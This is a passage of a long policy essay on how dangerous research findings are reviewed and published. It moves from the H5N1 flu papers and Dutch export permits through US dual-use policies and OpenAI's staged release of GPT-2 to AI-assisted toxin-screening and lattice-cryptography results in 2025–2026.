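It is hard to tell how much of the reversal came from the science, because between December and March the manuscripts changed, new field data on the virus emerged, and the diplomatic problems with redaction became clearer. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that Kawaoka believed the board had come to understand the public health implications better. Outsiders could not fully check this because some of the evidence was unpublished or classified.

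The second review was flawed as an appeal because the board was reconsidering its own advice. But it took less than four months, and the authors could present new evidence and answer questions in person. By comparison, Philip Karn had spent a year on two appeals to the State Department over his encryption disk, and lost both.

### An export licence for a manuscript

*Science* could not print Fouchier's paper on the NSABB's approval alone, because the Dutch government wanted to decide for itself. Many Dutch officials hoped to block publication, and export control was the only legal tool they had. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012), the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament on 7 March 2012 that sending the detailed information outside the European Union (EU) required a permit. No European government had previously required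 a permit to submit a manuscript to a journal.

The legal basis was EU Regulation 428/2009, which controlled the export of listed dual-use items and the technology needed to develop, produce or use them. The list included highly pathogenic H5 flu viruses. E-mailing controlled technology to someone outside the EU could count as an export, and anyone who did so without a permit risked up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. The regulation exempted information in the public domain and basic scientific research, which it defined as work done principally to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily aimed at a practical objective.

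Fouchier maintained that he did not need a permit, but eventually applied for one. The Dutch government met international experts in The Hague on 23 April, according to records of the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2012). Four days later Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible for foreign trade, granted the permit. In *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken, Landbouw en Innovatie*, Bleker (2012) told parliament that he had taken account of the NSABB's positive advice and the US government's decision to follow it. The NSABB, which could not block papers in the United States, thus influenced the Dutch government's decision on whether to allow this one. *Science* published the paper in June.

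Enemark doubts that Dutch officials could have weighed the risks and benefits rigorously. They had no undisputed figures for the likelihood of an attack or an accident, and no common scale for comparing public health gains with security losses. He also criticises the regulation for offering only two choices, full publication or censorship, and proposes a third, a permit to send the findings to named recipients.

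The Erasmus Medical Center continued to contest the permit requirement after the paper came out. The government rejected its formal objection in December 2012, and the dispute went to the District Court of North Holland in Haarlem. On 20 September 2013 the court ruled for the government, reasoning that the regulation gave priority to preventing the spread of weapons, so judges should read the exceptions narrowly.

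Fouchier's lawyer argued that the methods were already well known. The court found that the study went beyond them, and it took *Science*'s willingness to publish the paper as a sign that the findings were new. By that reasoning, the public-domain exception offers little help to researchers publishing original work, since journals usually want new findings.

The court also rejected the claim that the work was basic research, because it regarded developing an airborne virus as a practical goal. It added that scientists do not have the right to decide whether their own work is basic, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on Dutch biosecurity policy, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier called the work fundamental research but said elsewhere that it was aimed at preventing bird flu or finding vaccines.

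In mid-2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds. Fouchier had asked for a permit and received it, so he had suffered no damage that a court needed to remedy. The appeal court believed the lower court should not have taken the case. The judges did not decide whether the research was basic, which left open whether the government had been entitled to demand a permit.

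Researchers therefore cannot challenge the permit requirement once they have obtained a permit, and they risk prosecution if they publish without one. Van der Bruggen understood the judgment to allow a challenge before applying or after a refusal. But such a case might take years, and few scientists could delay a paper that long. The Baltimore film exhibitor in *Freedman v. Maryland* had faced a similar problem and broke the law to get a ruling.

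The Dutch government did not change its position. Schippers, the health minister, replied to a parliamentary question in Ziengs and Schippers's *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid* (2015). She said that the judgment left the export control system intact and that researchers still had to check before publishing whether they needed a licence. A year earlier the government had rejected a proposal for a permanent commission to advise scientists on dual-use questions, because it thought its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that neither office was independent.

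He also noted that a paper in a Dutch journal might not formally need a licence, even though its contents could spread worldwide within minutes. As far as he knew, neither court had considered this.

### Criteria built on a list

The NSABB thought that somebody should have identified the risks of the H5N1 work long before the manuscripts were ready to publish. The US government adopted this principle in a policy released on 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's second review. The policy required federal agencies to review certain research they funded or conducted, so it applied to experiments as well as papers.

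Slides from the NIH set out the test in three steps:

1. Does the research involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins?
2. Does it aim to produce one of seven listed effects? These include making an agent more transmissible, changing which hosts it can infect and helping it resist treatment.
3. Does it meet the definition of "dual use research of concern"? This is research that, on current understanding, can be reasonably expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

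Research that met all three conditions needed extra oversight and a plan to reduce the risk. The *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2014), a companion policy, extended oversight to research institutions from September 2015.

The H5N1 experiments would easily have met the conditions in the first two steps, because highly pathogenic avian influenza was among the 15 agents and the researchers had changed how the virus spread. A list like this lets scientists tell in advance whether their project is likely to need review, although the third step still requires judgement.

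The list can miss a dangerous experiment that involves something not on it. The 15 agents included no coronavirus, for instance. Export control lists had a related problem when COVID-19 appeared. In *COVID-19, SARS-CoV-2, and Export Controls*, Millett and Rutten (2020) found that it was unnecessarily unclear how the lists applied to the new virus, because they relied on biological classification and genetic features. Millett and Rutten suggested controls based on genetic sequence, disease or function.

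In 2017 the government added separate guidance on potential pandemic pathogens, under which a panel at the health department reviewed proposals referred to it before they were funded. Critics thought the policy caught too little. Reason (2025) reported that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The panel never vetted NIH-funded work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which the magazine thought it should have reviewed. NIH officials have disputed that this work met the guidance's definition.

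The Biden administration combined these policies in 2024, and the new version was due to take effect in May 2025. In Executive Order 14292, issued that same month, President Trump told officials to replace it and suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous "gain-of-function" work, meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes the 2024 policy as introduced and "then quickly rescinded".

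### Criteria built on consequences

The replacement took another fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, dropped the list of pathogens. It lists seven outcomes much like the old seven effects, but applies them to research on any biological agent that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Agencies may not fund such research if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes. If a project has only the potential to produce one, an agency may fund it after a new review body has checked that it is not in the prohibited category.

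This closes the gap that coronaviruses exposed, but it also requires scientists and officials to make much harder predictions. A project counts as having potential if experts would generally expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Significant consequences include harm to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment, with examples ranging from overloaded hospitals to trade losses. Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether an experiment qualifies. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Other experts told Infection Control Today, in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), that the restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

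If this policy had applied when Fouchier first sought NIH money, the agency might well have refused him, and the journals would have had no paper to consider. The policy contains much less about finished manuscripts. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work. Funded researchers may have to warn a journal before they submit, and their institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. But the policy does not require a licence to publish, and ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), says it is not intended to impede publication of basic or applied research.

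The 2026 policy's reach depends mostly on federal money. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reported that no overarching federal law governed laboratory safety and security, and that federal policy generally did not cover private research outside the rules on certain dangerous agents. The 2026 policy states that stopping all such research would take new legislation. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funds must report relevant work paid for by others, while those without federal funds are only encouraged to adopt similar procedures.

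The policy also lets researchers develop models and software, and even design new biological agents on a computer, unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The restrictions apply once they propose to create the agent in a laboratory. An interagency group is to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

As of December 2026 the new policy has formally replaced its predecessors, but the transition runs into 2027. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Research institutions have until mid-January to set up their own review committees. In July NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until it had its own requirements in place.

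### Who hears an objection

Under the 2026 policy, the scientist who leads a project must first state in writing whether the proposed work meets either definition, and an official at the institution must certify that the application is accurate. They can lose their federal funding for a deliberately false denial, and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The review body may audit up to a quarter of all denials each year. A cautious scientist therefore has good reason to declare a project when in doubt, even though this will delay it.

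The scientist and a committee at the institution then prepare a full assessment of risks and benefits. The review body should give its recommendation within 90 days where feasible, or 30 days in an expedited case. Its members are to include officials and outside specialists, and it must publish their names and report each year on its recommendations. The funding agency makes the decision.

The policy provides no appeal against the recommendation or the agency's decision. It also doesn't guarantee authors the chance Fouchier and Kawaoka had in 2012 to question the evidence in person, although the body may ask them for more information. A scientist who disagrees can redesign the experiment or look for private funding, which the policy does not prohibit.

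## GPT-2 and staged release, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, restricted the release of GPT-2, a model it had built itself. No outside body reviewed the decision, whereas the H5N1 researchers had been able to argue their case to an outside board. GPT-2 wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights).

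GPT-2 was weak by today's standards. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it wrote reasonable passages about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. But it could stay coherent for a page or more, which earlier models could not. OpenAI feared people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published a technical paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, and withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

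### OpenAI's reasons and timetable

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and describes how OpenAI reached this decision. Staff had been trying out GPT-2 for months, and some people warned against releasing it before the US elections of November 2018. Staff also wanted to set an example, because they expected later models to be more dangerous and thought researchers should get used to caution early. In January 2019, Google researchers mentioned that a related design might generate realistic long articles. OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish in the usual way and wanted to shape the discussion first.

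OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

In May OpenAI adopted "staged release", publishing progressively larger versions of GPT-2 and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million on 20 August and the full model on 5 November. (OpenAI's early posts gave slightly lower figures for the smaller versions.) OpenAI listed the factors it weighed, including how easily people could use each version, how soon others might replicate it, signs of misuse and demand from legitimate users. It set no threshold for any of them, so outsiders could not use the list to predict when the next release would come.

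### Evidence gathered between releases

OpenAI let four outside research groups study the larger versions under agreements that limited the groups to approved projects. A group at Cornell University tested whether readers believed news stories written with GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that in one test 72% of readers found the stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the test measured what a human and the model could do together. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious.

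By November the Cornell group had rated the credibility of three sizes of GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the one with 774 million scored 6.72 and the full model scored 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model, but the evidence was thin. The methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) describes a first round with 125 people per version and a single story about North Korea, and in groups of that size a gap of 0.19 points could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also judged the full model's risk relative to the August release. By that standard, a developer could eventually release a dangerous model through a series of small increases in risk.

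Detecting generated text was harder than OpenAI had hoped. In August it estimated that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. In November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written posts would flag 50,000 in every million, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%.

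Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and anarchism. This showed that extremists could misuse the model, but not that any had. OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but by November it had found "no strong evidence of misuse". It had little chance of finding much, because people ran the published versions on their own computers and OpenAI had no logs to search.

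### Replication by outsiders

Holding back the full model could work only until someone else published an equivalent. Shevlane puts the computing cost of producing one at roughly $25,000 to $50,000, which many organisations could afford.

Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI asked OpenAI for access so they could study defences against machine-written disinformation. OpenAI offered them a demonstration of one of the smaller withheld versions, without the weights. The researchers decided they could not do the research that way and built their own model, Grover, which specialised in fake news articles. In late May they published its training code but gave the largest version only to researchers who e-mailed them. They released that version to everyone in September.

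In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI's head of policy spoke to him the next day about possible misuses, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that laboratories needed a habit of caution before they built something more dangerous. Leahy agreed and did not publish his model, which later turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's.

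Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, did publish a replica of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release. They had also wanted to study GPT-2 and failed to get access. Google had given them $500,000 worth of computing, though Gokaslan thought a patient person could replicate the model for under $10,000. Google had also provided computing to Leahy, and Shevlane suggests it wanted to advertise its chips. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model of its own.

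Other companies cooperated. Hugging Face, which develops language software, held back its larger models until OpenAI released its own. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, did the same out of respect for its colleagues, although it thought they had exaggerated the risk of fake news. Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success, because a malicious user had to wait four to seven months to download something similar to the full model. OpenAI said in November that it was keeping to its original plan even though larger models were already public. One of its senior staff told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

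Nobody had the authority to coordinate publication decisions across organisations. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, held a dinner for researchers and managers. The guests could not agree on whether companies should check research for malicious uses before publishing it, and the Partnership had no power to require such checks. OpenAI also found that it often didn't know whom to contact at other organisations.

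There was also no one outside OpenAI to hear an appeal. A researcher who was refused access could only ask OpenAI again or build a replacement. Building a replacement worked for Zellers and for the Brown students, much as Charles Hansen's letter had ended the hydrogen bomb case. But a published replica is also available to attackers, so replication is a poor substitute for an appeal.

### Hype and closed science

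*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to attract media attention. The reaction was made worse because journalists had been able to try GPT-2 before most researchers could. Shevlane points out that when a laboratory says its model is dangerous because it can do something new, it also claims credit for a scientific advance, so the warning sounds like advertising whatever the laboratory's motives.

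Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, made a more detailed case in The Gradient's *OpenAI*. He accepted that society must restrict physically destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but thought that technologies that deceive people lose most of their power once everyone knows about them. Photo editing, in his view, had done little damage because the public had learned to distrust photographs. He also argued that withholding models would stop researchers from checking and building on each other's work, and that if OpenAI wanted a delay, it should commit to a release date. An opposing essay, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

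OpenAI replied, in part, that AI researchers were the wrong people to assess some of the risks. One of its policy staff told Shevlane that they could study detection but had no idea how someone might use the model to topple a government in East Africa, so OpenAI was consulting disinformation experts. The interviews also suggest that the staff were sincerely worried, though they also wanted to make a statement. The point about expertise is fair, but the complaint about access is harder to answer. OpenAI had only four partner groups, and researchers it left out built the replicas that undermined its plan.

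The online criticism may have given a misleading picture of what most researchers thought about restrictions in general. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a September and October 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. It found that 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). The survey described this as a strong norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing, which is much milder than giving someone a veto. While 84% said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. OpenAI had published its methods and withheld its largest models, so its policy was compatible with what most respondents thought authors must always share. However,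 respondents were not asked to judge that policy, and only 17% of the 3,030 people contacted took part.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

OpenAI and its critics both borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI spoke of "responsible disclosure", the security researchers' term for warning a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. Its critics argued that attackers would find the technique anyway and that defenders needed to study it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined whether these arguments work for AI.

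Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it. It therefore makes the most difference to people of middling ability, who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the common excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, because if everyone reasoned that way, everyone would publish.

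For defenders, it matters whether they already knew about the threat, how many people will work on a solution once they hear of it, and whether an effective solution exists. Someone then has to implement it, which may be cheap or very expensive.

Software flaws do well on most of these points. Attackers can often find a flaw independently, so secrecy gives limited protection. Programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. By contrast, when a researcher published a weakness in master-key locks in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building.

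Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to resemble the case of the locks, because they exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can fix.

The full GPT-2 model shows how the factors combine. A government with its own AI researchers could have trained an equivalent, so publishing the weights would have given it little. A small propaganda group without money or expertise would have gained much more, since it could have downloaded the model and trained it further on its own material. Defenders would have gained examples of the model's output, which help in building a detector, but large platforms such as Facebook already employed people who could make their own. The detectors were also unreliable, and an attacker with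 a copy of one could discard any text that it caught. Zellers's team found that text filtered this way was harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on it. Every platform would also have had to install a detector, or readers would have had to become more suspicious of everything, including true reports.

By this reasoning, publication favoured the attackers, although OpenAI found little misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe also tentatively conclude that publishing AI research in general will harm security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security. They leave out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress, so research that harms security might still be worth publishing.

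Cyber-capable models do not fit neatly into either of the two fields. Programmers can fix the flaws these models find, which are ordinary software flaws. But publishing such a model gives attackers a way to find more, and defenders must then fix them before attackers can use them.

### From publishing a model to controlling its use

After 2019 the largest laboratories became more reluctant to release their language models. In early 2020 Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters but did not release the weights. Later that year OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which cost at least ten times as much to train as GPT-2, and offered it as an online service.

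Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that structured access was a better approach than staged release, because a developer cannot choose which parts of a model to publish so that only the good uses remain. A smaller GPT-2 was worse at writing fake news, but also at everything else. Microsoft had the same problem with a chatbot that sometimes gave offensive answers. It published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute online could do anything with the model, and the others could not use it at all.

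Because GPT-3 stayed on OpenAI's computers, OpenAI could set rules for its use. It considered some proposed uses generally safe, such as picking out keywords; banned others, such as spam; and judged others individually, such as writing social media posts. Shevlane argued that such rules would hold only if users could not copy the model or alter it to escape them. He thought outside researchers could still examine it through OpenAI's service, which might have satisfied Zellers. AI companies now use the same approach to decide who can use their most cyber-capable models.

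Structured access gives the developer a great deal of power, and Shevlane acknowledged that a company with a service to sell might decide badly and answer to nobody. He replied that publishing a model does not distribute that power either, because it lets people use the model as they like but gives them no say in how others use it. Governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access instead, and he suggested a central service that would host many developers' models and have experts decide who could use each one. Without such an arrangement, a user whom the developer turns away is worse off than the researchers were in 2019, because a larger model is much harder to replicate.

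## Papers reporting dangerous results found with AI, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, some researchers who had obtained dangerous results with AI faced the older question of how much of a paper to publish. A team led by Microsoft had used AI design tools to get altered toxins past the checks on DNA orders, and Anthropic's models had found a new attack on a family of encryption methods. The team and Anthropic both consulted outsiders before publishing.

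### Protein design and the screening of DNA orders

A scientist who designs a protein on a computer usually has to order the DNA that encodes it, so the companies that make DNA have a chance to stop dangerous projects. They check who the customer is and what the sequence would produce. Their software generally looks for similarity to known natural sequences, as James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience explained in a Microsoft Research podcast. AI design tools weaken this check because they can suggest unfamiliar sequences for proteins that may still work in the same way as natural ones.

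Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, investigated the problem in late 2023 while preparing a case study for a workshop. They used freely available AI tools to generate thousands of altered versions of the poison ricin, then asked Twist and another large supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, to run the sequences through their screening software. Most of the altered toxins might have evaded such systems, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The team worked only on computers, so it could predict the proteins' shapes but did not know whether they would be poisonous.

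Horvitz and Wittmann showed a draft paper to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. A White House biosecurity official called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, using the computer security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. The team also followed computer security practice by working privately with the companies until they had a fix, and then telling everyone else.

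Wittmann recalled that the major screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. But a fix that caught altered ricin might have missed other toxins, so the team repeated the exercise with 72 proteins, made up of 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. The confidential work took ten months in all. In about July 2024 the team described the flaw and the fix to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries.

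Before the fixes, the screening tools varied widely, and some flagged hardly any of the altered proteins that looked most likely to keep their function. The updated versions flagged more of them. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder follow-up test in which the updated tools largely performed well, though two of the four suppliers needed newer versions to do so. Laboratory work with harmless proteins also suggested that current design tools may not easily produce a protein that both works and escapes the updated software. The researchers still expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve.

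### Who may see the withheld data

The team took much longer to decide what to publish than to fix the software. Wittmann said they wrote the paper within a month, expanded it within two, and then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to include and how to release it. Some of the government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts they consulted wanted full publication so that other people could check the work and build better defences, while others thought the details could help an attacker.

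A December 2024 preprint left out many sensitive details. When the team submitted the paper to *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of them. The version that *Science* published on 2 October 2025 included more detail than the preprint, and the team arranged for other researchers to apply for the rest.

To decide what to hold back, the authors asked whether publishing each item would increase the risk, given what was already public. The AI tools were open source, so anyone with enough skill could repeat the work, but ready-made results would save them effort. The authors sorted the sensitive material into three tiers: the altered sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening had caught, and the computer code.

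The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds this material and decides who gets it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants must sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive the material.

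Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said the process should give most legitimate researchers access. Applicants need a reason for wanting the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS tells anyone it refuses why, and invites them to reply if they think it is wrong. This is an improvement on the secrecy order George Davida received in 1978, which came without reasons. But the reply goes back to IBBIS rather than to a separate reviewer. IBBIS also has ties to the authors, since Alexanian is one of them and Microsoft gave it an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

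The restrictions have no fixed end date, though the scheme provides for declassifying material once the risks subside, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. A patent secrecy order, by contrast, comes up for renewal every year. An annual review of the IBBIS material would be easy to add and would suit a field whose tools change quickly. Diggans wanted researchers to repeat the whole study every six months, because the design tools it used were already two years old when the paper came out.

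The scheme gives qualified scientists a way to get the withheld details. The NSABB had no such system in 2011, when it wanted to redact the H5N1 papers. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access to hazardous information. Restricting access was also easier than it would have been in 2011, because most of the defenders who needed to act were DNA suppliers, and they had received the fix long before the paper appeared. In the H5N1 case, health officials and virologists all over the world might have needed the methods. IBBIS also holds the follow-up study's sensitive data under the same scheme.

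Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described a weakness of controlled access to documents at a National Academies workshop in April 2025: "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control." IBBIS cannot retrieve a file it has already shared, and it does not control the open-source design tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes managing access to the tools themselves. That could work for a tool that stays on its developer's computers, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

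### Looking for a general test

The Microsoft team spent well over a year on one paper, and few researchers could spend that long. *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (National Academies, 2025) describes a workshop where about 250 people from universities, companies, government and publishing discussed how to handle such research more systematically. ("In silico" research takes place on a computer instead of in a laboratory.) Many participants favoured checking, and perhaps restricting, a small amount of high-risk work and publishing everything else openly.

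They had more trouble deciding who should do the checking. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, said that journals were the last step and that somebody should assess the risks before a paper reached them. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, which stores research data, warned against making researchers responsible for a tiered system. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a research funder, thought that funders were less able to analyse the risks than the researchers who built the models. Michael Imperiale, an original member of the NSABB, agreed that researchers knew their work best but said they often didn't recognise its dangers.

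Imperiale also doubted that journals could stop much. The American Society for Microbiology had set up a committee after the H5N1 dispute to examine worrying papers submitted to its journals. According to the National Academies, the committee had asked some authors for changes but had never rejected a paper over safety or security. Most participants suggested that an authoritative working group write a framework for information hazards (true information that could cause harm if it spread), starting with the most dangerous work.

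The American research institute RAND published a framework of this kind for its own biosecurity research that October. Under *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), the lead researcher fills in one form while drafting the proposal and a second within eight weeks of starting work, or by the midpoint of a shorter project, then repeats both at the end. The assessment scores the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and a five-by-five grid uses the scores to place the project in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Managers review the answers with help from an independent body. Most projects should pass quickly. A high-risk project may continue without publishing its methods or data, and in rare cases the institution may stop the work.

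This deals with Imperiale's complaint that review comes too late, and it doesn't depend on a list of pathogens. But scoring a risk doesn't make people's judgements of it better informed. In 2012 the NSABB's members disagreed about whether Ron Fouchier's virus was dangerous in the form he described, so they would presumably have put it in different squares of the grid. The process also begins with the researcher's own opinion. Someone who answers that the project is unlikely to produce hazardous information can skip the rest of the first form, although managers still see the answer. RAND acknowledges that self-regulation can fall short.

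Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to automate the initial screening of papers. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 biology papers posted on the preprint server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. A search for terms from official control lists and the 2024 US policy on dual-use research narrowed these to 2,361. The AI model GPT-4.1 then scored each of the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Twelve criteria came from the US policy, and the researchers devised the other five, which covered matters such as production details. The model scored each paper three times, and the researchers flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

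The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. If it had flagged the other 1,361 at the same rate, the total would be about 550, or roughly 1% of all the preprints. Human experts could probably read that many over two years. A flagged paper was not necessarily dangerous. When the researchers tried the method on a 2026 preprint from outside this sample, the model flagged it, although its topic, how bat coronaviruses spread to other species, is a normal subject for public health research.

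The researchers checked the method with 500 biology preprints that the word search had excluded and 500 random preprints from a server used mainly by other sciences. Both groups scored close to zero. The model could therefore recognise papers on relevant subjects, but this test could not show whether it distinguished dangerous virology papers from harmless ones. Testing that would have required a large number of ratings from human experts, which the researchers did not have.

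The scores were also unstable. GPT-4.1 read the same papers three times, and agreement between its readings ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 depending on the criterion, on a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Only eight of the 17 criteria reached the level the researchers considered adequate for exploratory work. A second AI model gave the 1,000 papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so the number of flagged papers depends heavily on which model reads them. The researchers also give some criteria different names in different parts of the paper, which makes those results hard to interpret.

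Titles and abstracts leave out most of the methods, where the details most useful to an attacker would be. The criteria were also no longer official by then, because the US government had withdrawn the 2024 policy. Automated scoring might help a preprint server decide which papers a person should read first, but refusing a paper because of its score would be hard to justify to an author, since a second run might give a different score.

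### The lattice cryptography results

Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography on 30 November 2026. This kind of cryptography hides a secret in a grid with many dimensions, which is easy to navigate with the key and very hard without it. Cryptographers want it because large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break much of the encryption now in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has based two of its replacement standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on lattices.

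Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find the attack, according to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026). On 16 November, it shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. The group discussed them that month at an invitation-only meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic says Claude found a new approach to quantum-resistant cryptography problems*, 2026). Word may have leaked, because AI and security researchers speculated for days about a "bombshell" in encryption before Anthropic announced anything (Newsroom America, *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected*, 2026).

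The Record (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a computer program had checked the proofs. Reviewers therefore had less need to look for mathematical errors and could concentrate on what the results meant for real systems. The panel published its view in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers.

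The most prominent result is a method that a quantum computer could use to attack certain problems on structured lattices. These lattices have extra algebraic regularity, and NIST's two standards use them because they are efficient. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means that for a problem of size *n*, the number of steps grows roughly like *n* raised to some power of log *n*. For large *n*, this is much faster than an exponential attack, whose steps grow like 2 to the power of *n*.

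The new method outperforms earlier attacks only when *n* is very large. Against the standards as currently used, it would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. CIRG called the method's scale "galactic". The result matters for the future because longer keys would add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

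Anthropic's other findings were more reassuring. It found no improved attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers, and no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give an attacker less to exploit. Some of its results strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices.

CIRG expected others to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new encryption anyway, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. It also advised them to choose the highest security level they could support, combine methods based on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a method quickly. It wanted NIST to standardise a wider range of alternatives. Anthropic said its long-term confidence in structured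 lattices had fallen, though it still ranked both standards among the strongest available. On 3 December NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards, in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026).

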